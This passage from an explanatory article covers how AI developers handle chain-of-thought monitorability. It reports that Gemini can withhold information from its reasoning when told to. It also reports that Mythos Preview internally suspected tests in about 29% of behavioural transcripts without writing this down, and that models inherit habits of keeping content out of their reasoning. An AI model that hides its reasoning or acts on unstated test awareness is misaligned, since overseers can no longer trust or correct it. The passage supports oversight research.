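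### What the developers say they do now

Both companies still aim to keep direct pressure off the reasoning. In a December 2025 addition to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic said it still had not trained on the model's chain of thought. Its April 2026 report repeats the policy with two exceptions. One is the 8% error, and the other is that Mythos Preview learned to imitate some transcripts from earlier models that had already passed through filters able to read the reasoning.

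OpenAI's wording is a little looser. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues wrote that the company aims to avoid applying "strong" optimization pressure directly to the reasoning. OpenAI also promised to report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models for as long as its safety strategy relies on it, and added results to the cards for several older models. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi summarizes that model's card as showing monitorability mostly similar to that of past models.

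According to Anwar and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported that its Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can withhold information when told to. A good score on ordinary tasks therefore shows how open a model tends to be, but doesn't rule out that it could withhold information if it had a reason to.

Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It relies on the narrower claim that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the text, Mythos Preview probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it. The model can still have shorter thoughts without writing them down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading the model's internal activations detected signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral testing, although it wrote nothing about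 this in its reasoning.

Redwood suspects that the accidents aren't the main reason for such gaps in Claude's reasoning. A model's reasoning isn't sharply separate from its answers, so habits that training rewards in the answers can spread to the reasoning through the parameters they share. Models can also inherit habits from their predecessors. Early in its training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had imitated still earlier ones, in a chain that goes back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.
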